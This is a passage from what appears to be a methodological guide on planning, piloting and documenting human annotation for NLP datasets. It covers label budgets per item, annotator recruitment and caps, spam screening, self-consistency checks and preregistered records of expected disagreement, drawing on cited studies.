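Weights can also correct training data. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated two equally common types of annotator, one more likely to call a tweet offensive. They started with six labels from each type per tweet, then deleted three from the type more likely to say "offensive". The weights were 0.75 for the type with six labels and 1.5 for the type with three. Since the second weight is twice the first, they included each label from the type with three twice.

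Models trained on the corrected labels predicted what proportion of annotators would find a tweet offensive about as well as models trained on the balanced labels. Models trained on the uncorrected labels did worse, and the gap grew as the two types became more different. Yet all the models predicted a simple yes or no about equally well, so a team that checked only that would not have noticed the problem. For hate speech, which was much rarer, the correction did not clearly help overall, though it appeared to help on tweets that divided annotators.

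Real groups differ in less tidy ways than Eckman and colleagues' simulated ones. Copying labels also adds no new opinions, and it doubles the influence of anyone who was careless. Weighting cannot help with items that no group member labelled. With three randomly chosen annotators, a group with a 13% share would have no member on 66% of items. The team therefore has to assign enough group members to each item before considering weights.

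### More items or more annotators per item

Röttger and colleagues mention a toxicity study with 641 annotators and 15 posts, a design that resembles an opinion survey. If everyone labelled every post, the study produced 9,615 labels. A group making up 13% of the annotators would have about 83 members labelling each post, enough to estimate how their labels differ from everyone else's to within about 12 percentage points. With five annotators per post, the same number of labels would have covered 1,923 posts, but most posts would have had at most one annotator from the group.

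Ordinary datasets are much closer to the second design. Of the four that Maurer and colleagues analysed, D3CODE averaged 31.7 annotators per item, Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness ratings averaged 8.7, and the other two averaged between four and five. A group making up 13% of annotators would average about four people per item in a dataset like D3CODE, and fewer than one in the two datasets with the fewest annotators per item.

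Suppose a team can afford 6,000 labels:

| Annotators per post | Posts | Chance that a 13% group is represented on a post | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,000 | 34% | Training a filter to apply a written rule |
| 10 | 600 | 75% | Training a model to predict how opinions are spread |
| 100 | 60 | Almost 100% | Comparing groups on particular posts |

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, measured this trade-off for the common task of comparing two models to see which matches people better. They built a simulator from real datasets. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the human annotators, and model B drew from a distribution mixed with random noise. They then looked for the smallest number of labels that reliably showed A was better. The table gives results for three subjective datasets at 30% noise, with the number of annotators per item that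 gave the clearest result.

| Dataset | Comparing majority votes | Comparing the full spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Kumar and colleagues' data) | 2,500 labels, 1 annotator per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| Offensive comments (D3CODE) | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |

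For example, suppose 70% of people call a comment toxic, and noise has reduced model B's rate to 64%. If we collect many answers from the people and from each model, all three majorities will be "toxic", so comparing majority votes can't distinguish the models. Comparing the percentages shows that B is 6 points off, but only if there are enough answers to estimate both well.

*Don't Label Twice* supports the first column with a proof that, if the only aim is to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers, the best use of a budget is to collect one label each on as many items as possible. Korn and Welty, two of the researchers behind the simulator, say in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that most evaluations use one to five annotators per item, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten.

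The second column needs some caution because a thousand labels at 120 per item cover only about eight comments, too few to judge a toxicity filter. The simulator treats items as interchangeable draws from one distribution, whereas real comments include sarcasm, slurs, threats and much else. A real test set needs enough items to cover the kinds of comment that matter, regardless of the simulation's result.

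The simulator also treated every label as independent, ignoring that an annotator who is harsh on one item tends to be harsh on the next. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) preserved these habits by resampling real annotators' labels in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. On the toxicity data, where the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments, comparing majority votes then took 2,500 labels instead of 500. For one measure of the spread of answers, the labels needed rose from 500 to 1,000 and the best number of annotators per item from 9 to 20.

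In this later study, even majority votes on the chatbot conversations worked best with 40 annotators per item, compared with one annotator in the earlier study. The best number depends on how the simulation works, so teams should not copy it exactly. In both studies, though, measures of the spread of opinion tended to need more annotators per item than majority votes did, so that pattern is more dependable.

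Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 sentence-inference items with 100 labels each, and trained models on the labels of randomly chosen subsets of annotators. Training on all 100 annotators' labels improved on training on only the majority label, and the table shows how much of that improvement each subset achieved.

| Annotators per item | Predicting the spread of answers | Predicting which items divide people |
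|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three annotators are often enough to show roughly how large the majority is. Identifying divisive items also depends on the shares of annotators who choose the less common labels, and estimating those takes more people. Kohli used the same items throughout, so these results don't show whether the money would have been better spent on more items.

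Each further label on an item usually adds less than the one before. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, tested how well some annotators' emotion labels for a line of dialogue predicted another annotator's label for it. In three datasets, the second extra label improved predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

This suggests giving most items a few labels and concentrating the rest on items the team has listed as likely to cause disagreement. With 6,000 labels, a team could put three annotators on each of 1,500 posts and 100 on each of 15 others. If half of those 100 come from the group of interest, the team can compare the two groups on each of the 15 posts to within about 20 percentage points, and still have 1,500 posts for training. Because the team chooses the 15 posts for their likely disagreement, it can't use them to estimate how common disagreement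 is in the whole collection.

### Platforms that don't match the population

The calculations so far assume random recruitment, but most teams recruit from whoever has signed up to an online platform. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which US workers on Mechanical Turk were disproportionately white and young. Díaz and colleagues cite research in which more than 60% of US crowdworkers were women, while men were the majority in most other countries. One proposed reason is that work from home attracts people who look after children. These pools may have changed since, so a team should ask its own annotators rather than rely on old figures.

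Quotas and weights can correct the proportions of each group, but not for how people within a group were recruited. A 70-year-old who labels posts online for money probably spends more time on the internet than most 70-year-olds. If the team expects older people to find forum language unfamiliar, a quota filled from a paid labelling platform may show no difference even though one exists. Recruiting some older people elsewhere, such as through a community group, would test this better.

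Papers often leave out details that readers need to check these choices. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers frequently reported how annotators were recruited and how much they labelled, but often left out their social background and language proficiency.

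### Capping each person's share

A few people can produce most of the labels even when the annotator pool is large. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues point out that crowdsourcing projects often set no limit on how much one person can label, so a dataset may mainly reflect the opinions of its busiest annotators.

Suppose 100 people label posts, three to a post, and five of them do 60% of the work in equal shares. If the posts go out at random, those five supply at least two of the three labels on roughly two-thirds of the posts, and so can decide the majority vote. We can estimate how many equally active people such a pool is worth:

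effective number of annotators = 1 / (sum of each person's squared share of the labels)

The five busy people each have a 12% share and the other 95 have about 0.42% each. The squares of all 100 shares add up to about 0.074, and 1 / 0.074 is about 14. If personal habits strongly affect the labels, the overall rate of "offensive" labels is about as unreliable as if only 14 people had taken part.

The remedy is a cap on how many items each person may label. The smallest possible number of annotators follows from the cap:

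minimum annotators = items × labels per item / cap

For 2,000 posts with three labels each, a cap of 60 labels per annotator requires at least 100 people. A lower cap brings in more people, but it raises training costs and gives the team less evidence about each person, which makes it harder to tell a strict annotator from a careless one. A higher cap makes more sense for prescriptive labelling, where annotators may need hours to learn the rules and the team doesn't want their personal opinions.

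### Screening out spam without removing dissent

Teams have to remove annotators who click through without reading, but a common way of finding them is to look for people who disagree with everyone else. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers. Spammers made up 19 of the 123 annotators in the DICES chatbot conversations and 40 of the 207 in a survey of Mechanical Turk workers' opinions.

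The researchers ranked annotators by three scores and removed those at the bottom. The scores were average kappa with the other annotators; MACE, which estimates how likely each annotator is to give the true answer; and CrowdTruth, which penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items. In the opinion survey, none of the scores classified annotators more accurately than keeping everyone. On DICES, kappa and MACE helped a little, and worked best when used to remove only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of annotators. As the researchers removed more annotators, the average labels moved away from those of the honest annotators, and the answers generally became less varied.

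Most spammers' labels looked much like anyone else's. The spammers who stood out were less random than honest annotators, because they tended to repeat the same answer. Suppose the majority label is "not offensive" for 80% of posts. Someone who always clicks "not offensive" will match the majority 80% of the time, but a careful annotator who disagrees with it on a quarter of posts will match it only 75% of the time, so a filter based on agreement would remove the careful annotator first.

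Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators by these methods. But 15% to 19% of the annotators in their data were spammers, so most of them would remain. A team therefore also needs checks that don't depend on agreement about disputed items.

More elaborate statistical models may help separate spam from systematic disagreement between groups. The model in *NUTMEG* (2025) largely did this in simulations, but it worked less well when an item had too few annotators from the minority group. Over-recruiting small groups can therefore also make screening fairer.

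The clear cases described earlier are a simpler check, but their correct answers need to vary, or someone who always gives the same answer may pass. Suppose a team includes ten clear cases, five offensive posts and five inoffensive ones, and requires eight correct answers. Someone who always clicks "no" gets five right and fails. Someone who clicks at random passes about 5% of the time, and a careful annotator who gets one clear case in 20 wrong fails about 1% of the time. Raising the pass mark to nine would stop more random clickers, but about 9% of careful annotators would then fail.

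A team can also show annotators some items twice and check whether each person's answers match. An annotator with an unusual opinion will tend to repeat it, while someone clicking at random will repeat their answer to a yes/no question only about half the time. But someone who always clicks "no" will also be consistent, so this check works best alongside the clear cases. Very short completion times are another warning sign, although an experienced annotator may just be quick.

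Practice rounds can remove dissenters before labelling starts, as in the comparison of research reports described earlier. For descriptive labelling, the practice items should have answers that don't depend on taste. For prescriptive labelling, it is reasonable to test whether people can apply the rule.

Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid. Such penalties encourage annotators to guess the expected answer, so a team that wants honest disagreement should tell them that it will not reject work because it disagrees with the majority. The team should also compare how many people from each group its checks remove. If far more older annotators than younger ones fail the clear cases, for example, some of those cases may be less clear than the team thought.

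## Testing the predictions in a pilot

A list of expected disagreements is a set of guesses. Nedoluzhko and colleagues knew their Czech texts well and still got two of their main predictions wrong. A pilot, a small trial round of labelling, lets a team test its guesses while it can still change the instructions and recruit different annotators.

### Designing the pilot

Suppose a team will label forum comments "offensive" or "not offensive". It expects annotators who rarely read forums to object more to friendly swearing. It also suspects that its instructions don't make clear how to label a comment that quotes an insult. Its pilot needs comments with friendly swearing, comments that quote insults, and some comments that annotators should agree on.

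| Comments | Number | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly swearing between users | 15 | People who rarely read forums choose "offensive" more often, and repeat that answer later |
| An insult quoted in order to criticise it | 15 | Both groups split until the instructions cover quotation |
| Clear insults and clearly harmless remarks | 15 | Almost everyone agrees |

The team recruits ten people who read forums daily and ten who rarely do. All 20 label the 45 comments and give a short reason for each label. Two weeks later they label 15 of the comments again, five from each row, which brings the total to 1,200 labels.

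The clear comments are there for comparison. If the two groups label those differently too, friendly swearing doesn't explain the difference, and one group may be stricter or less careful.

A random sample might contain hardly any friendly swearing, so the team has to pick items deliberately. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models that includes advice on working with expert annotators, recommends filling the trial batch with varied and borderline cases. It also recommends checking the draft guideline against a checklist before the pilot, so that annotators don't waste time on gaps the team could have found alone.

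Annotators should work independently, on the same screens they will use later, since layout alone can change labels.

A pilot with twenty people can reveal only large differences between groups. If the share of comments containing swearing that a person calls offensive has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points within each group, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of ten is about 22 points. The prediction may therefore still be right even if the pilot finds no difference.

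### Why some items need a second label

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply to labelling a model that survey researchers have long used. If someone who watches three hours of television a day answers the same question twice, they may report two hours and then four. A simple version for labels is

label on one occasion = what the annotator takes to be right + momentary slip

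Chew and colleagues split an annotator's view of the right answer into a reading that annotators share and that annotator's personal departure from it. Their full model also allows for items that are hard for everyone and annotators who are generally unreliable.

If each annotator labels an item only once, the labels show the total disagreement but not its causes. When one annotator answers "offensive" and another "not offensive", they may hold different views, or they may share a view and one of them made a mistake.

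Suppose two annotators label 1,000 comments. They share a view on 800 and differ on 200, and each enters the wrong label by mistake 10% of the time. When they share a view, their labels conflict only if exactly one of them makes a mistake, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. When their views differ, their labels conflict with probability 0.82.

- Conflicting labels despite a shared view: 800 × 0.18 = 144 comments
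- Conflicting labels because of different views: 200 × 0.82 = 164 comments

Only 53% of the conflicts reflect a real difference in views. If both annotators label everything again, the team can count only the conflicts in which both repeat their first answers. About 131 of these come from different views, and about 13 from a shared view where one annotator made the same slip twice, so the proportion of real differences rises to 91%.

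Annotators may remember their first answer if they see an item again too soon. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per annotator, each after at least 20 other items and preferably in a different session. That can be as little as about 5% of the items in a large project, but it is at least a third of a pilot with 45 comments. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of an annotator's consistency, because someone whose true consistency is 75% could easily score anywhere between 56% and 94%.

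### How often annotators change their answers

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 people label 50 items from each of four datasets, then label them again two weeks later. The researchers chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed on.

| Task | Agreement with other annotators | Agreement with own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
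| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People changed about 26% of their answers, which is not much less than the 33% on which they disagreed with someone else. A few careless annotators can't explain this, because even the most consistent person changed 18.5% of their answers.

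The simple model gives a rough estimate of how much of the measured disagreement is real. For the offensiveness question, a slip rate of about 15% would produce the 74.4% self-agreement. Two people who shared a view would then agree 74.4% of the time, and two who differed would agree 25.6% of the time. For two people to agree 68.3% of the time, as observed, they must share a view in about seven cases out of eight. Their labels therefore conflicted in about 32% of cases, but their views would differ in only about 12%. This estimate assumes that slips are no more common on divisive items than on others, which may be wrong.

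Other projects report different rates. Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators gave the same answer 93.4% of the time when asked again about sexist comments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, though that standard is easier to meet than giving an identical answer.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of 75 repeated comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this gap could be due to chance, though it makes sense that weak preferences would change more easily.

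How consistent annotators are evidently depends on the material, so a team has to measure this on its own data, though few do. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how consistent annotators were with themselves. Many of the other papers had no need for such a check, but 56 is still a tiny number, and more than half of those papers concerned machine translation.

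### Comparing the two kinds of agreement

Abercrombie and colleagues propose considering agreement between annotators together with annotators' self-consistency, for a whole dataset or for one item. The percentages show the share of their 200 items in each of the four combinations.

| | Annotators disagree with each other | Annotators agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| They repeat their own answers | Varied but settled views (14.5%) | A straightforward item with good instructions (40.0%) |
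| They change their own answers | An ambiguous or difficult item, or poor-quality labelling (36.5%) | Coincidence, mass spamming or a shift in values across the population (9.0%) |

Abercrombie and colleagues then tried to validate the table by having two researchers mark each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. These judgements were not significantly related to either kind of agreement, and the team accepts that the experiment failed to support its idea.

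The failure doesn't prove the table is wrong. The two researchers' agreement with each other was at best moderate (kappa from 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task), so their judgements were a poor standard. With only 16 annotators, chance could also shift an item's self-consistency by about 20 percentage points and put the item in the wrong cell.

A more basic problem is that "varied but settled views" includes people who have settled on different readings of the instructions. The table can help the team choose which disagreements to look into, but the team still has to read annotators' reasons to find out what they disagree about.

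### Answers without a settled preference

Some of this instability may come from the non-attitudes described earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks of whether a preference is real:

- Show the same item later. Large changes suggest that the annotator has no real view of it.
- Reword the item without changing its meaning. Large changes suggest that the annotator is reacting to the wording.
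- Swap the order of two replies. If the choice follows the position, the annotator may be saving effort.
- Compare related items. Ratings that follow no pattern suggest that the annotator has no coherent position on the issue.

Using the first check on PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which a person gave the same exchange two ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and another 14 as preferences that people seemed to construct on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could consider that reply balanced or evasive. The proportions are uncertain because the researchers relied partly on their own view of whether anyone could have a stable preference about such content.

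The second check used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

Removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of the requests. Here, though, the researchers judged consistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different requests on one theme, relative to that person's ratings in general. Someone who gave 10 to a question about how schools store grades and 90 to a request for a pupil's home address could count as inconsistent about privacy, though both ratings are sensible.

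The result also depends partly on having fewer annotators to draw from. In simulations with five annotators per request, using only the more consistent half of the pool changed the majority label for 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. So some labels would probably have changed whichever half the researchers removed.

Filtering can also shift the labels in one direction. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, so keeping only their ratings would make a safety filter stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may discard valid information and that nobody yet knows whether it improves the resulting models.

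Removing annotators who answer the same question differently the second time is most likely to wrongly exclude people with mixed feelings. Suppose someone finds a joke slightly more offensive than not, and would answer "offensive" 60% of the time. Their two answers will match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, almost the same as the 0.5 for someone clicking at random. If a team removes both kinds of annotator, opinion will look more settled than it is.

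The clear items help to tell these two people apart, because a careful but ambivalent annotator will still answer them consistently. It therefore seems better to exclude only people who also change their answers on clear items. For the rest, the team can store both answers and offer an "unsure" option. On a numerical scale, the team can also use repeated ratings of clear items to estimate how much attentive people's ratings normally vary.

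### Disagreement that disappears after a revision

If clearer instructions remove a disagreement, unclear instructions probably caused it. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) gives an example from sentence inference, where guidelines may not cover whether two sentences refer to the same person. Disagreement that comes from the text itself is more likely to remain after the instructions are clarified.

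A team that retests only the items its annotators disagreed on can easily conclude that revised instructions worked when they made no difference. Suppose two annotators share a view on every comment but each slips 10% of the time. They will give conflicting labels to about 18 comments in 100. If they relabel those 18 under the same instructions, they will conflict on only about three.

Something similar may have happened with 250 texts that two annotators rated again for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*. The correlation between their ratings was much higher the second time, at 0.678, and exceeded the correlation between each annotator's own first and second ratings. But the sample included texts chosen for large initial differences, which would tend to shrink on a second rating anyway.

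A fairer test uses new comments of the same kind and a new group of annotators. The team randomly gives half the annotators the old instructions and half the revised ones, then compares how often annotators agree within each half. It should also read the reasons they give for their labels. If they write "I think this is harmless, but under the rule it's harmful", they are following the revised instructions instead of their own opinions. That is fine for prescriptive labelling, but descriptive labelling is meant to collect those opinions.

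### Disagreement that follows a prediction

A predicted difference of opinion should appear on the items the team named and be weak or absent on clear items. Annotators should also take the same side when they label an item again.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) uses a similar test on political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, annotators disagreed most often over whether a text was "negative" or "neutral". The researchers attribute this to the texts themselves, which often criticise indirectly. In later batches, confusion increased between all the labels at once, which the researchers attribute to annotators labelling inattentively and working at different times.

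The team also needs to check annotators' reasons for their labels. In VariErr, a dataset that Chew and colleagues analyse, four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained each label. Two months later they judged everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. An annotator who rejects their own earlier explanation probably made a mistake. If an annotator accepts someone else's explanation for a different label, both labels may be legitimate.

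Chew and colleagues also suggest looking at who accepts whose explanations. Items that everyone struggles with are probably just difficult, but annotators who regularly accept each other's explanations and reject other people's probably share a way of judging. In a small pilot, annotators can review a few dozen explanations this way, though four people are too few to reveal distinct groups.

### Disagreement nobody predicted

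When annotators disagree unexpectedly, it helps to look at which labels they confuse and which annotators confuse them. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) had three people label the emotions in 1,677 short passages of *The Old Man and the Sea*, then looked for similar patterns in two larger datasets.

Some pairs of emotions often appeared as alternatives for the same passage, which suggests that the categories overlap. Annotators also differed in which emotions they would combine, so they may have drawn the boundaries between emotions in different places. Some apparent disagreement was missing data. One annotator had chosen an emotion for only 184 passages, and a careless analyst would have counted the blanks as judgements that no emotion was present.

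Öhman and colleagues stress that these patterns don't establish causes. A team that finds such a pattern should add it to its list as a new prediction and test it on new items, because a search through enough labels will turn up some patterns by chance.

### A pilot with 50 samples

In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot for each of seven datasets. Ten professional annotators labelled about 50 samples and asked questions about confusing cases. The researchers answered the questions and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten annotators then labelled each of 1,500 samples per dataset.

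The researchers conclude that the remaining disagreement came from difficult samples, not unclear guidelines. They report that the five annotators each chose a different label for only about 1% of samples, and argue that unclear guidelines would have caused random divergence much more often.

This argument is weak because an unclear rule usually has two plausible readings rather than five. Such a rule would split annotators three to two, and the 1% figure would not count that split. Three of the seven tasks offered only two or three labels, so annotators could not give five different answers. One of those tasks still contributes 1.1% to the average, so the figure must also include samples with no single most common label.

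In one of Ke and colleagues' examples, annotators had to choose a spending category for a payment to a tea house. The guidelines listed beverages under "Food & Dining", and bars and chess rooms under "Culture & Leisure". Three annotators chose "Food & Dining" and two chose "Culture & Leisure". The researchers treat this as real ambiguity, and a tea house does fit both categories, but one sentence in the guidelines saying which category takes priority would settle the matter.

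The annotators also all came from one company, were aged 25 to 37 and had degrees, so differences related to age or education had little chance to appear. The team collected no repeated labels that could identify slips. Many of the remaining disagreements may well be real, but showing that would require repeating some samples and testing whether extra rules removed the disagreements.

### Predicting disagreement with language models

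Finding divisive items before hiring anyone would save money. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers some support for using language models to do this. For most of the models tested, answers varied more between prompts on texts that had also divided human coders. The main exception was a Mistral model, whose answers tended to vary less on those texts. Of the six simple text features the researchers tried, including hedging language, only length predicted human disagreement.

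*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less often their majority label matched the experts' label. Model disagreement is useful for finding gaps in a guideline, but people won't necessarily disagree about an item that is hard for models.

The same researchers tried to make models imitate particular experts by giving them the experts' writing and PhD dissertations. The imitations gave similar answers, while answers from different companies' models varied much more. A team therefore shouldn't expect a model to predict how forum readers and other people will differ just because the prompt describes them.

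A more demanding test is to predict what share of people will choose each label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives models the human annotators' guidelines and compares the predicted shares with the real ones. It cites earlier work in which models had limited success at this for sentence inference. Dong and colleagues' simulated raters were also only moderately accurate. Many of the models in these studies now have stronger successors, which may do better.

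For now, a team can reasonably use several companies' models to suggest items for the pilot, but not to decide which items will divide people. The pilot should also include items on which the models' outputs agree, since such items sometimes divided people in Nedoluzhko and colleagues' study. The team can then check how many of the divisive items it would have found using the models alone.

### When to stop revising

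Some projects revise their instructions until agreement is high enough. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), for example, does this until disagreement falls to an "acceptable range". The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed often pursued high agreement because outsiders expected it, even when they thought it a poor measure of quality. A team can always reach such a target by merging categories or adding a rule such as "if in doubt, choose 'not offensive'", even if this doesn't make the labels more useful.

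Annotators' consistency with themselves is a better standard. If they all took the same view of each item, they would agree with each other about as often as with themselves. In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, the gap between these two rates was 14 percentage points for sentence inference but only 4 for deciding whether an expression refers to something. Clearer instructions might close much of the first gap, but they can't raise agreement much on the second task unless they also make people more consistent with themselves.

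A team could stop revising when all of the following are true:

- On items that the instructions are supposed to settle, annotators agree with each other nearly as often as with themselves.
- On clear items, both kinds of agreement are high.
- The reasons from the latest round, which used new items, reveal no further gap that a rule should close.
- On items meant to record opinion, the team has checked that the revisions did not suppress the differences it wants to keep. Low agreement on these items is not a reason to continue.

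It should also set a maximum number of rounds in advance, and drop or separately label any kind of item that still fails.

Suppose the forum team adds a rule that quoted insults are "not offensive" if the writer condemns them. On new comments, annotators agree with each other about quotations 88% of the time and repeat their own answers 90% of the time. They still disagree about friendly swearing, mostly according to how often they read forums, and they give the same answers two weeks later. If annotators have no trouble with the clear comments and their reasons reveal no new gaps in the guidelines, the team should stop revising the guidelines, even if the overall kappa is low.

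## Writing the record

By the end of its pilot, a team knows which disagreements it expected and which surprised it. People who use the labels later can learn this only from a written record, and they can trust the predictions in that record only if the team wrote them before seeing the labels. Existing schemes for documenting datasets cover much of what such a record needs but place little emphasis on predictions.

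### What existing schemes ask

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their properties and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for data, with questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and uses. They advise creators to read the questions before collecting any data, so that they can spot problems early, and to write the answers as they finish each stage.

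The labelling questions in the January 2020 version of "Datasheets for Datasets" cover whether anyone labelled the data, whether the team kept the raw data, and whether the labelling software is available. Another covers who collected the data and what they were paid. Disagreement would fit most naturally under a question about "errors, sources of noise, or redundancies", but a team that listed the items it expected annotators to disagree on there would be describing differences of opinion as faults.

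Data statements go into more detail about annotators. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, suggest reporting annotators' age, gender, race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status, first languages, training and proficiency in the language of the data, and the same information for the people who wrote the guidelines. They recommend drafting as much of the statement as possible before collecting any data, because people forget why they made their decisions. They also recommend revising the draft often and numbering the versions. If a team notices early that its annotators differ from the people whose language they will label, it can account for the difference when writing its guidelines. This comes close to predicting disagreement, but the section on annotators only describes who they are and doesn't identify the items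 they will disagree about.

CrowdWorkSheets, the scheme by Díaz and colleagues, deals with disagreement most directly. Its questions about formulating the task are, in short:

- What is subjective about the task?
- What does the team assume about annotators?
- How did the team choose the wording, and how did it check that annotators understood it?
- What risks did the task pose, and did annotators know about them beforehand?
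- What exact instructions did annotators receive?

The questions about selecting annotators cover these points:

- Should some perspectives count for more, and how did the team find people who hold them?
- Would some perspectives be harmful to include, and how did the team screen them out?
- Did the team select people by demographic characteristics, and what does the resulting group look like?
- Could those characteristics have affected the labels?
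- Does the group include the communities that a model trained on the data would affect?

Later questions cover whether the team analysed patterns of disagreement and how individual answers relate to the released labels. Many of the questions are in the past tense, so a team can answer them after the work is over. Díaz and colleagues illustrate this with an invented project on toxic tweets, in which the team expects annotators to imagine a tweet's missing context and expects people who have experienced online harassment to call more tweets toxic. These are predictions, but a reader can't tell whether the team made them before it saw the labels, or what result would have proved them wrong.

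Other schemes mostly describe a finished dataset. *Data Cards* (2022) has fields for the number of annotators and their expertise, languages, locations and genders. *Healthsheet* (2022), for medical data, also has questions about how far the labellers agreed and which definition of a label the team used, since a condition such as acute kidney injury has several. None of the questions described here requires a team to state in advance who will disagree, on which items and in what pattern.

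### Agreeing on concepts before labelling

*Interrater Disagreement Resolution* (Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti, 2021) proposes three steps before labelling starts. First, the researchers set out their research question and hypotheses. Next, they write the task and guidelines, preferably with the annotators' help, and include an "ambiguous" option. Annotators who choose it must name the source of the ambiguity. Finally, everyone must agree on what the key concepts mean before labelling can begin.

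The statement "missiles explode" illustrates the need to document likely disagreement before labelling begins. In one study, annotators disagreed about whether it was true of some, most or all missiles. Those who said "some" were probably thinking of missiles that actually explode, and the others of what missiles can do.

Oortwijn and colleagues also describe a group that answered six questions about philosophy articles without first defining every term. Kappa was about 0.71 overall but only 0.45 for the two questions about "wide-scope claims", a term the annotators turned out to understand differently. That difference may have lowered agreement, but those questions may also have been harder. Another group defined its concepts first and still began with a kappa of about 0.65, though on a different task.

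The procedure suits prescriptive labelling because Oortwijn and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign of a badly specified task, unless the researchers set out to study disagreement. Their hypotheses concern the research question, not where annotators will differ. A team can use their third step to clarify confusing terms, but it still has to write its predictions about disagreement separately.

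### The fields of the record

The record has eight fields. The team fills in the first three once for each question it asks, and the other five once for each axis of disagreement it expects.

| Field | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose and population | What the labels are for, and whose judgement they should represent |
| Mode of labelling | Descriptive or prescriptive |
| Bounds | Which labels count as legitimate for each kind of item |
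| Expected axis | Who will differ, or which readings will, on which items and why; what pattern this should produce; and where no difference should appear |
| Decision | Capture, clarify or remove the difference |
| Design choice | The wording, recruitment or number of annotators that carries out the decision |
| Data to collect | The facts about annotators and working conditions that the team needs to check the prediction |
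| Pilot check | What result would count against the prediction, and what the team would then do |

The last five fields depend on one another. If a team predicts that people will react differently in their second language but doesn't ask for anyone's first language, it can't check the prediction. If it plans to ask about religion but no prediction involves religion, it should drop the question unless it has another good reason to ask. A team that reads across from prediction to pilot check can catch both problems while they are still easy to fix.

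### Why the record needs two dates

The team dates version 1 before the pilot and version 2 before the main round. This borrows from preregistration, in which researchers state what they will do and what they expect to find before they begin. Preregistration is common in medicine and psychology but rare in language technology, according to *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021). In the usual routine, described in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), researchers file the plan on a public website that timestamps it, follow it as closely as possible and report any departures.

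Many projects already run a trial round without writing down their expectations. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026), for example, recommends that at least two experts independently label a sample of perhaps 40 to 50 articles and then discuss their disagreements. That can improve the definitions. But once people have seen a disagreement, they easily believe they expected it, so without a written record the team won't learn how much it tends to overlook.

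Chance patterns can mislead the team too. Suppose it compares annotators on 20 unrelated characteristics, none of which affects the labels. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one appears to matter is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, or 64%.

If the team writes its record after the pilot, it could honestly mistake that accident for a confirmed prediction.

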